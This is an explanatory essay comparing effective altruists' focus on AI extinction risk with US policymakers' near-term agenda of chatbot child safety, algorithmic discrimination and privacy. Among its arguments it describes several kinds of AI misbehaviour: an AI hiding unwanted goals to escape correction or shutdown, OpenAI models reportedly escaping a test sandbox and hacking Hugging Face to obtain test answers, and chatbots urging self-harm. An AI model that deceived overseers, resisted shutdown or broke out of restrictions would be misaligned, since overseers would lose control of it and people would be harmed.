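# Existential risk and near-term harm in US AI policy: the effective altruist and policymaker agendas compared

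## What are the two agendas?

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy in the United States pursue two broad agendas. The first is to prevent an AI catastrophe, which at worst would be human extinction. Many of its advocates come from the effective altruism movement and argue that this goal should come before others. The second is to address harms that AI already causes or that people expect soon, such as discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy, unsafe chatbots and lost jobs. Most policymakers have spent their time on these harms.

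The labels "effective altruist" and "policymaker" are both loose. Plenty of people who fear that AI could cause human extinction have nothing to do with effective altruism, many effective altruists never work on AI, and "policymakers" covers officials who agree on very little. Both terms need careful definition before anyone can ask whether the agendas conflict.

### Effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) splits it into an intellectual project, finding the best use of those resources, and a practical one, acting on the answer. "Good" here means wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally, though MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, treats this as a working assumption. The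 definition doesn't include a duty to give, and 80% of the movement leaders surveyed in 2015 wanted to leave it out.

Anti-malaria bednets are the usual example of EA in practice. MacAskill, a founder of the movement, says that in 2016 alone it protected 6.5 million children with bednets, spared 360 million hens from cages, and helped turn technical AI safety into a mainstream area of machine-learning research. This range of causes is typical of the movement. Its questions, as listed in Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*, include what the greatest threats to humanity are and which charities help people or animals most per dollar.

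MacAskill's definition of effective altruism does not mention AI, and someone who accepts it fully can work on malaria. It leaves room for AI risk because he does not restrict "evidence" to controlled trials. No trial could measure the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries, and he says that question calls for other methods.

### Existential risk, catastrophic risk and longtermism

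The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) applies the term to any risk whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. The AI case that worries people most is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Such a system would cause an existential catastrophe if it killed everyone, but a catastrophe can be existential without extinction. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade as horrible but "endurable", since humanity could eventually recover. A permanent worldwide regime of that kind would count as existential, even with billions of people still alive under it.

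A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, that need not end humanity. Bostrom's example of a conventional world war fits this definition. For AI, the standard case is a novice who makes a pathogen with a model's help and kills a million people. Speakers in Washington often use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably, but the difference matters for working out who agrees with whom, because an official can spend a whole career on engineered pathogens and have no opinion about extinction.

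Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may live then. MacAskill proposed the word in 2017. Economists often discount future wellbeing by something like 1.5% a year. At that rate, a life saved a thousand years from now has a weight of 1/1.015^1000, or about one three-millionth of a life saved today, and storing nuclear waste so that it stays safe for a thousand years looks hardly worth the money. Longtermists reject this discounting and give the two lives equal weight, so the storage looks important. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill go further and defend "strong" longtermism. Thornley's *Summary* states this as the view that the most important feature of present actions is their impact on the far future.

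People who hold longtermist views are often also concerned about extinction, but neither position requires the other. Someone who thinks AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone this century has enough reason to act for the sake of people alive today.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across most mental work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. In September 2026, however, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to use "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. In federal documents written after that, "superintelligence" may refer to an ordinary chatbot.

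### The near-term agenda

The near-term agenda is policy work on AI harms that are already occurring or that people expect soon. The phrase covers a cluster of concerns, with no single organised group behind it. One well-known case is a hiring tool that learned from data in which most employees were men and marked down women's applications, including résumés with phrases like "women's chess club captain". *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (Axios, 2022) cites that case alongside a hospital model for predicting sepsis, which performed poorly and raised so many false alarms that it caused "alert fatigue".

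People can see what went wrong in either case without predicting the future. The victims are identifiable, an employer or a hospital chose to use the system, and often a law already applies. Job losses fit this description less well because much of the worry is about the next several years.

### From a giving pledge to an executive order

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can at Oxford in 2009. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Seventeen people chose the name "effective altruism" on 3 December 2011, while setting up the Centre for Effective Altruism. By 2019, according to MacAskill, more than 3,500 people had taken the pledge. The foundation Good Ventures was also giving away over $200 million a year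 on the advice of Open Philanthropy, the EA-linked funder now called Coefficient Giving. Some of Open Philanthropy's money went to AI well before most politicians took an interest. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, mentions a reported $30 million for OpenAI in 2017.

The White House set out much of the near-term agenda on 4 October 2022, in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). It contains five principles:

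- Automated systems should be safe and effective.
- Algorithms should not discriminate.
- People should have control over data about them.
- They should know when an automated system affects them, and why it reached its result.
- Where appropriate, they should be able to opt out and deal with a human being.

The blueprint was guidance and did not bind companies. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy applied it to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. It therefore covered a crude scoring formula for benefit claims, but might not cover a very powerful model that nobody had yet put to such a use. The office also asked for an algorithmic impact assessment, which documents how a system may affect people, and for testing before release, with the option of not releasing the system. People who fear catastrophe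 ask for something similar for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

On 26 January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, released the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Congress had called for it in a 2020 law, and NIST received about 400 sets of comments on the drafts from more than 240 organisations. NIST's examples of where people meet AI risk are chatbots, job applications and loan applications, which are all near-term. But the framework defines risk more broadly, by how probable an event is and how bad its consequences would be, and it includes long-term and short-term risks, likely or unlikely. NIST cautions that failing to measure a risk does not show that the risk is either high or low. It also does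 not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. A civil-rights lawyer and an effective altruist could therefore both adopt the framework and set opposite priorities.

Four months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the best-known public statement of the fear of extinction. Its single sentence declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023). The organisers kept the statement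 short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, according to the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. They also wanted signers to see how many others shared that concern.

The short sentence does not give a probability, explain how extinction would happen or propose a policy. It also commits its signers to less than many readers assume, because *a* global priority need not be the top one. In the same press release, the Center for AI Safety called it crucial to address the harm AI was already doing, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, listed misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks.

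President Joe Biden put the two agendas into one document on 30 October 2023, which the Federal Register published as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, count more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies. Biden began with fraud, discrimination, disinformation and displaced workers, and promised to enforce existing consumer-protection law against AI harms in fields like housing and healthcare. Other provisions dealt with what the order calls "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health, and Biden gave three examples of how:

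1. by making it much easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
2. by enabling powerful cyberattacks;
3. by evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

The last of these describes loss of control without using the term. Under the order, companies developing such models had to tell the government about their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests, including any tests for self-replication. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, this requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. Running at full capacity, a cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to reach the 10^26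 threshold.

The civil-rights provisions in Biden's order applied according to how a system was used, as the blueprint had, and relied heavily on existing laws. The reporting rules instead applied according to the scale of the model, before anyone had shown any harm. They were fairly light, since a company that filed its reports could continue training.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to a note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. This ended both its civil-rights provisions and its reporting rules. Another order that month (Federal Register, 2025) directed Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. NIST's framework, which is based on the 2020 law, did not depend on Biden's order. Extinction returned to congressional debate in September 2026, the same month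 that several heads of AI companies called for slower development.

### Who holds which view

Trump's officials responded to those calls by attacking effective altruism by name. According to Scribner, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the Trump adviser David Sacks placed EA-linked organisations in a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Both attacks treat the movement and the fear of extinction as one thing, and the two do overlap. EA-linked donors have funded AI safety research for years and have also paid for some policy staff in Washington. *Time* found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early employees and funders.

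But the fear that AI could destroy humanity is much more widespread than the effective altruist movement. Neither Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. The 2023 signers included professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia. Meta's leaders did not sign, but Giella reports that by late 2026 the company's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was warning that humanity could hardly expect to control AI that improves itself without constraint. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Effective altruists cannot account for that figure, because they are few and unrepresentative of the public: in a 2024 survey, their average age was about 32 and 70% leaned left. However, people who see a moderate risk do not necessarily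 want Congress to deal with it first.

The policymakers are at least as mixed. Some, like the officials behind the blueprint, are allies of civil-rights advocates. Others work with child-safety campaigners, who want limits on what chatbots may do with minors. Security officials worry about weapons and cyberattacks. The risks that concern them are more often catastrophic than existential, so they fall somewhere between the two agendas and could partner with supporters of either.

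Some policymakers oppose AI regulation. They argue that safety rules would let China overtake the United States, and Trump has dismissed the idea of an AI takeover: "The whole thing is a hoax." Rejecting the existential-risk agenda does not make them supporters of the near-term one. The order Trump revoked protected job applicants and patients as well as guarding against rogue models. On many questions, the sharper division may be between people who want AI rules of some kind and people who want very few.

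The two agendas can be compared in four ways. They may differ in their priorities, meaning which harms come first when time and money are short. They may differ over evidence, since a rejected job applicant can document an injury but nobody can document an extinction. Their proposed laws may differ, or may require much the same testing and reporting. Finally, the agendas may conflict, so that attention to one reduces attention to the other. Critics of the extinction debate say this happens, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. Agendas with different priorities don't necessarily compete, so showing that these two do requires evidence of what legislators, agencies and the press did.

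## Why do effective altruists put AI catastrophe first?

The effective altruist case for putting AI catastrophe first is an argument about where one more dollar, or one more career, does the most good. It runs in five steps:

1. People who want to do the most good should rank causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability.
2. AI could cause human extinction, or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential.
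3. The chance of this is not negligible.
4. Extra work can lower the chance.
5. Preventing an AI catastrophe therefore deserves priority over most other causes.

Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and still not put AI catastrophe first. They may think that nobody knows how to lower the risk, or that some other cause does more good per dollar.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

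MacAskill presented the ranking method to a general audience in his 2015 book *Doing Good Better*. Scale is how much better the world would be if somebody solved the problem. Neglectedness is how little money and labour already go into it, and tractability is how much progress extra effort would bring. Effective altruists often write the three as a product:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

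The terms on the right are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Their intermediate units cancel, leaving good done per dollar. Neglectedness matters because the same sum expands a small field by a larger percentage. $10 million enlarges a $100 million field by 10%, but a $10 billion field by 0.1%. If a 1% increase buys the same progress in both fields, the money does 100 times as much in the smaller one. That assumption can fail, since a field may be small because nobody has found anything useful to do in it.

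For years AI risk scored very well on neglectedness. *Loss of control*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, the EA careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, estimates that about 300 people were working on catastrophic AI risk in 2022 and that a few thousand are now. The guide notes that one conservation group, the Nature Conservancy, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. AI risk is still a small field next to environmental protection as a whole, but it has grown perhaps tenfold in four years. By the formula, an extra dollar has a tenth of its former effect in a field that has grown tenfold, unless the problem has become more serious or easier to work on.

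Effective altruists claim that AI risk has become both more urgent and more tractable. 80,000 Hours expects powerful systems sooner than it used to, which leaves less time to make them safe. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that more capable models have made experimental safety work easier, so the main shortages are now of money and talent. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, is fairly credible on this because he spent most of his time at the funder on global health and at first doubted that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought.

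### From capable AI to extinction

Most versions of the extinction argument use two ideas that Bostrom developed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. One is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, so intelligence alone would not make it benevolent. The other is that systems with very different goals would have the same reasons to stay switched on, resist changes to their goals and acquire resources.

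80,000 Hours uses these ideas to forecast how AI could cause a catastrophe. Companies are trying to build systems that can carry out long plans, because such systems would be worth a lot of money. But developers cannot reliably control which goals a system ends up with. For example, researchers trained an AI to win a simple video game race, and it learned to chase a coin that had always been on its route. When the coin was somewhere else, the AI sometimes lost the race. A much more capable system with an unwanted goal might foresee that people would correct it or switch it off, and so hide the goal until they no longer could. Companies and governments might deploy the system because it had passed its tests or because they feared a rival would deploy one first. If people then permanently lost control, that would be an existential catastrophe.

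There is now evidence for parts of this chain. In 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment without being asked to and hacked another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. The incident shows that models will get round restrictions to finish a task, but the argument also requires systems with lasting goals of their own. 80,000 Hours concedes that it has seen no substantial evidence of AI pursuing coherent, open-ended goals or systematically trying to undermine human control. It adds that such evidence might appear only late and be hard to detect. That is a fair point, but it also means that the absence of evidence can't count for much on either side.

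Estimates of how likely the whole chain is vary widely. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 1 in 10 over the next hundred years, and the chance from all causes at 1 in 6. 80,000 Hours cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 5% for an outcome as bad as extinction. It also cites a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts gave a 3% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100, while "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, gave 0.38%. None of these estimates comes from observed frequencies. But the argument does not depend on the high ones, because even a 0.38% chance of eight billion deaths is about 30 million deaths in expectation. Malaria, which kills around 600,000 people a year according to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025), would take about fifty years to kill as many.

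### What a billion dollars might buy

Even when the expected loss is large, an effective altruist needs to know how much spending would lower the risk before concluding that the money is well spent. The following example is hypothetical.

Suppose $1 billion of safety work lowers the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. With eight billion people alive, that saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. If the same money lowers the probability by only 0.001 points, it saves 80,000 lives at $12,500 each.

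GiveWell, a charity evaluator that looks for the programmes that save or improve the most lives per dollar, provides a natural comparison. For grants made from 2022 to 2024, GiveWell estimates these costs per life saved:

- $3,500 for vitamin A supplements;
- $4,000 for medicine that prevents malaria;
- $4,500 for cash payments that encourage childhood vaccination;
- $5,500 for bednets.

The hypothetical AI project beats all four programmes at $1,250 and loses to all four at $12,500. It breaks even when it reduces risk by between 0.002 and 0.004 percentage points. Nobody can measure the effect of safety spending that finely, so on present lives alone, either option could be more cost-effective. GiveWell can base its estimates on randomised trials and monitoring, and most of the people its malaria programmes save are young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person.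 However, its costs will probably go up, because more money for GiveWell's recommendations lowers the cost-effectiveness of the next grant, as Reid (2026) acknowledges in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*.

Counting future generations changes the result greatly. Extinction would prevent all future births, and longtermists count those lost lives as part of the harm. The table gives the cost per life under three assumptions about whose lives count.

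| Whose lives count (hypothetical $1 billion project) | Risk falls by 0.01 points | Risk falls by 0.001 points |
|---|---|---|
| The 8 billion people alive now | $1,250 | $12,500 |
| Those 8 billion and 80 billion future people | $114 | $1,136 |
| 100 trillion future people | $0.10 | $1 |

Eighty billion is roughly the number of births in the next 600 years at the current rate. Counting them is enough to make even the less effective version of the project cheaper than vitamin A. The figure of 100 trillion comes from Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), where it is the most cautious of three estimates. Bostrom's figures are larger. In a 2013 paper he assumed Earth could support a billion people at a time for a billion years, which gives 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. On that assumption, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth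 100 million lives. He concluded that, as a rule of thumb, altruists should maximise the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe.

At these prices, no health programme or rule against biased hiring software can do as much good for the same money. Critics usually have this version of the argument in mind.

### The case without future generations

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley think the longtermist argument is the wrong one to take to governments. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), they argue that if trillions of future lives are at stake, a government should lower existential risk even if its present citizens have to make extreme sacrifices, which voters in a democracy would not accept. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which officials already use for road safety and pollution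 rules, is enough to justify governments spending much more on preventing catastrophes than they do now.

The central quantity in such an analysis is the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,370 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death, so economists value a statistical life at $13.7 million. The US Department of Transportation used that figure for 2024.

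For the United States alone, with about 340 million people, the hypothetical project looks like this:

- If the risk falls by 0.01 percentage points, the project saves 34,000 American lives in expectation. At $13.7 million each, the benefit is about $466 billion.
- If the risk falls by 0.001 points, it saves 3,400 lives, worth about $47 billion.

Either benefit far exceeds the $1 billion cost. The project would break even if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 1 in 4.7 million. To match GiveWell's charities, counting everyone alive, it would have to lower the risk by at least 1 in 44,000. The government's break-even threshold is therefore more than a hundred times lower, even though the calculation behind it leaves out 96% of the world's population and everyone not yet born.

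The difference arises because rich countries spend far more to protect their own citizens than it costs to save a stranger abroad. The AI project costs $29,000 per American life saved in the better case and $294,000 in the worse one, which is expensive for a donor who could buy bednets instead but cheap by the US government's usual standards. Britain has a similar gap. Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child's life* says the British government will spend about $1 million to save a life, compared with about $5,000 for GiveWell's charities.

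This reasoning has limits. The value of a statistical life comes from small changes in risk, so it doesn't mean that a person could pay $13.7 million to avoid certain death. Some precautions, like refuges that would let a few survivors rebuild, do little for most people alive now and so fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley would let governments fund these as far as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people.

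A government that uses cost-benefit analysis should adopt every measure whose benefits exceed its costs, so it would not put AI catastrophe first in the way that longtermism does. A $1 billion chatbot-safety programme that prevented 100 deaths would also pass, because its benefits would be worth $1.37 billion. An official who accepts Shulman and Thornley's argument therefore has no reason to drop the near-term agenda, except where money or staff run short.

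### Objections and replies

Bostrom himself illustrated one objection with a case he called "Pascal's mugging". A mugger with no weapon promises you an astronomically large reward tomorrow if you hand over your wallet today. You don't believe him, but if the promised reward is big enough, even a minute probability of receiving it seems to give paying a higher expected value than refusing. If expected-value reasoning leads to that conclusion, perhaps nobody should trust it about extinction either.

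Defenders reply that a 5% or even a 1% chance of catastrophe is far higher than the chance that the mugger is telling the truth. That is true, but a donor should care about how much the donation reduces the chance of catastrophe, which in the weaker example is 1 in 100,000. Safety regulators often act on risks that small, but those risks are spread across millions of separate people, so a rule almost certainly saves somebody. Extinction is a single event that would kill everyone, so there is a 99.999% chance that the billion dollars makes no difference. Armies and nuclear safeguards also protect against single events of this kind, and few people think them irrational.

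Refusing to act on tiny probabilities also creates problems. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2023), the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that any theory of how to rank gambles has at least one of three unpleasant implications: it sometimes favours a minuscule chance of a huge gain over a sure good, it permits people to pass up arbitrarily large gains to avoid a minuscule extra risk, or it allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. A donor may still reasonably discount very small probabilities, but doing so weakens the longtermist case far more than the case based on people alive now.

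Another objection is that extinction wrongs only the people it kills. Many philosophers think an act is bad only if it is bad for someone, and people who never exist cannot miss their lives. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people would say the bigger difference is between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because only the worse one ends human history. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) also argues that creating good lives makes the world better. For readers who disagree with both, the relevant row of the table is the first, where the case for putting AI first depends entirely on how much the spending achieves.

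Even those who count future people may not get the enormous numbers. David Thorstad, a philosopher who has written several critiques of longtermism, points out that high existential risk makes the future *less* valuable to protect. If the risk stays at Ord's 1 in 6 every century, humanity can expect only about five more centuries after this one. At current birth rates that means some 65 billion people, far fewer than 100 trillion. To get the larger figures, a longtermist must believe that the danger is high now but will later fall to almost nothing and stay there. Ord does believe this, because he thinks humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and could learn to manage its new powers, but it is a substantial claim about the next thousand years. Even if the risk stays constant, though, the expected future is roughly as large as the one in the table's middle row, where the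 AI project still comes out ahead.

Tractability is, to my mind's eye of the sums above, the weak point.

80,000 Hours reports that most researchers in the 2023 survey thought aligning AI, meaning getting it to pursue the goals people intend, was harder than other problems in the field. Some safety work may backfire, for instance by making models more useful and speeding up their development. Suppose $1 billion has a 60% chance of lowering extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is then 0.002 percentage points, and the cost per present life saved rises from $1,250 to $6,250, which is more than bednets cost per life saved. Counting future generations does not solve this problem, because it increases the harm from a mistake as much as the benefit from a success.

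In reply, 80,000 Hours lists work that looks useful under many assumptions, such as monitoring models' written reasoning, confining them to restricted environments and planting fake credentials as traps. These measures are sensible, but it doesn't estimate how much any of them lowers the risk of extinction.

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, objects to the whole way of reasoning. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, accept that future people matter and that long-term risks deserve attention. They make four main criticisms:

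- Longtermists treat superintelligence as inevitable, when societies could choose which systems to build.
- Their calculations give personal guesses about unprecedented events the look of measured probabilities.
- The mathematics seems neutral but favours harms that are easy to count, and leaves dignity and justice out.
- Once extinction is in the sum, no present harm can outweigh it, so "one framework is designed to override the other".

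The charge of inevitability is the weakest, because the extinction argument requires only a real chance that companies will build such systems. Effective altruists who want to stop those companies plainly don't think the outcome is fixed. The charge of false precision is stronger. 80,000 Hours itself cites expert reviewers whose estimates of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. An effective altruist can answer that anyone who sets a budget is already guessing at the probability and may as well write the guess down, but that guess shouldn't be trusted as much as a trial of bednets.

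The disagreement about rights is moral, and no data will settle it. Someone who thinks a government must not tolerate discrimination, whatever the benefits, will not accept a calculation in which enough future lives outweigh it. Loi and colleagues also describe a risk that such calculations may miss: human rights violations could erode democracy, and weakened democracies might then fail to cooperate against existential threats. If so, some work on near-term harms would also reduce existential risk.

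Their claim about overriding is right for the bottom row of the table, but it does not apply to Shulman and Thornley's approach and poorly describes how the largest EA-linked funder spends its money.

### Where the money goes

According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, then $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

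Over the same period it has also given far more to global health. In July 2026 the funder raised that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). In November it added $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, including $2 billion for malaria, according to Reid. Its 2026 commitments to AI safety and to GiveWell's recommendations are therefore about equal.

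A strict follower of Bostrom's rule would not divide the money like this. Coefficient Giving says it has tried to make the last dollar do about as much good wherever it goes within a cause, and sometimes across causes. It also divides its budget between "worldviews" because its staff are unsure which moral assumptions are right. The funder says a lack of staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more on AI and biosecurity. If so, a dollar spent on malaria need not mean a dollar less for AI.

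Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan notes the awkward consequence that independent scrutiny of AI companies would come to depend on those companies' valuations. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, already relies on grants from Coefficient Giving.

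### Disagreement within the movement

Effective altruists disagree about this split. In *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, a thread on an EA forum, one commenter calls the decision to give GiveWell more money bad. Another felt "sticker shock" at the increase, but would object much less if the money did not come at the expense of other causes. Critics who favour global health have a different complaint. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, another discussion, reports that both organisations have lowered their funding thresholds, and one participant wants more support for rival ways of measuring wellbeing.

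Supporters of AI work also disagree about what to fund. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues for small early grants open to any applicant, because future large organisations need funding when they are starting out. Coefficient Giving has moved towards bigger grants, and has made most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks in 2026.

The sharpest dispute is over whether to pause AI development. Some effective altruists think safety research cannot keep up with the companies, so only a halt would greatly reduce the risk. Holly Elmore, who later led the campaign group PauseAI US, argued on the EA Forum in 2023 for taking that demand to the public. In the same debate, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would probably backfire. Belrose wrote that safety researchers learn by working with the newest models, and that a pause could push development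 towards less careful countries and end in a sudden jump in capabilities.

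## What do policymakers put first?

Policymakers mostly take up harms that constituents complain about and that their committee or agency has the power to address. In late 2026 these were chatbots that endanger children; biased decisions about jobs, loans and housing; loss of privacy; deepfakes and fraud; job losses; and data centres' demand for electricity. Few policymakers rank causes by how much good an extra dollar would do.

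States have done most of the legislating. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had one AI-related law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024, while national policy largely stalled. State attorneys general, who enforce consumer-protection law, have also brought some of the most prominent cases.

### Chatbots and minors

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, from cartoon figures to supposed therapists. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a breakdown closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with one of these characters, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. A wrongful-death suit that year alleged that the company's chatbots had exploited a child and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Several states then began investigating,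 according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

In 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). Early in 2026 it settled several lawsuits over self-harm and suicide before any verdict. Kentucky's attorney general has a separate suit. An October filing in that case alleges that the chatbots sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*).

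The company filed for bankruptcy the same month and put its users' accounts and chat logs up for sale. The attorneys general said these included 2.1 million accounts belonging to minors. The first bidder, formed the day before its bid, offered $10 million under a deal that put no privacy limits on the buyer (Hong, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, 2026). Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. On 2 December the company announced that the same bidder had won with more than $32 million, and that the buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts or data (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The buyer would still receive adults' chat histories with the platform. The sale needed court approval, and a hearing was set for 7 and 8 December.

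Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in its own courts and under its own consumer-protection law. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or others (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). They also say OpenAI misled the public about how well it tested ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It introduced a version for teenagers in August, and all the incidents in the complaints may predate that release. But Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, says some of the teenage version's protections don't work as intended.

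In August, nearly every state won stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with Meta.

Seven of the eight states suing OpenAI have Republican attorneys general, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and Florida had already sued in June. Child safety therefore has strong support in the Republican Party, even though the Republican president opposes many other AI rules. Attorneys general from both parties joined the Character.AI objection.

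Idaho's complaint goes well beyond child safety. It lists "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" among the harms of OpenAI's conduct, alongside lost loved ones and cyberattacks. But to win under consumer-protection law, Idaho has to show that OpenAI deceived or mistreated consumers, so a court could rule for the state without deciding whether collapse is plausible.

Colorado has also passed a chatbot law, the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services Act, and the state's draft rules for it would take effect on 1 January 2027.

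### Discrimination in hiring, credit and housing

Colorado was also the main test case for laws against algorithmic discrimination, and the near-term agenda has lost ground there. The state's 2024 AI Act would have required companies that used AI for "consequential" decisions, in fields such as employment, lending and housing, to take steps to prevent discrimination. It never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April, and Governor Jared Polis signed a law replacing the act on 14 May.

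Colorado's new law covers technology that processes personal data to produce outputs such as predictions, rankings or scores (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). When such a tool "materially influences" a consequential decision, the company has transparency and documentation duties, and the consumer has certain rights (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The main change, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026), is from preventing discrimination to giving notice. The old act would have required an employer to guard against bias in its hiring software, while the new one mainly requires it to tell a rejected applicant about the software.

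Business groups want the replacement narrowed further. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Colorado's attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber has a point that such a promise isn't binding, but the delay would leave applicants without the new protections for a year.

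The act has been repealed, but the Trump administration still named it in a July 2026 proposal against state AI laws, as Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

Other states have kept their rules. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to cover AI in employment, and AI Law Tracker lists the amendment as in effect since 1 January 2026. The Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025 with Earnest, a student lender, over claims that its AI underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Massachusetts could act without an AI law because lending discrimination was already illegal.

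### Privacy, deepfakes and fraud

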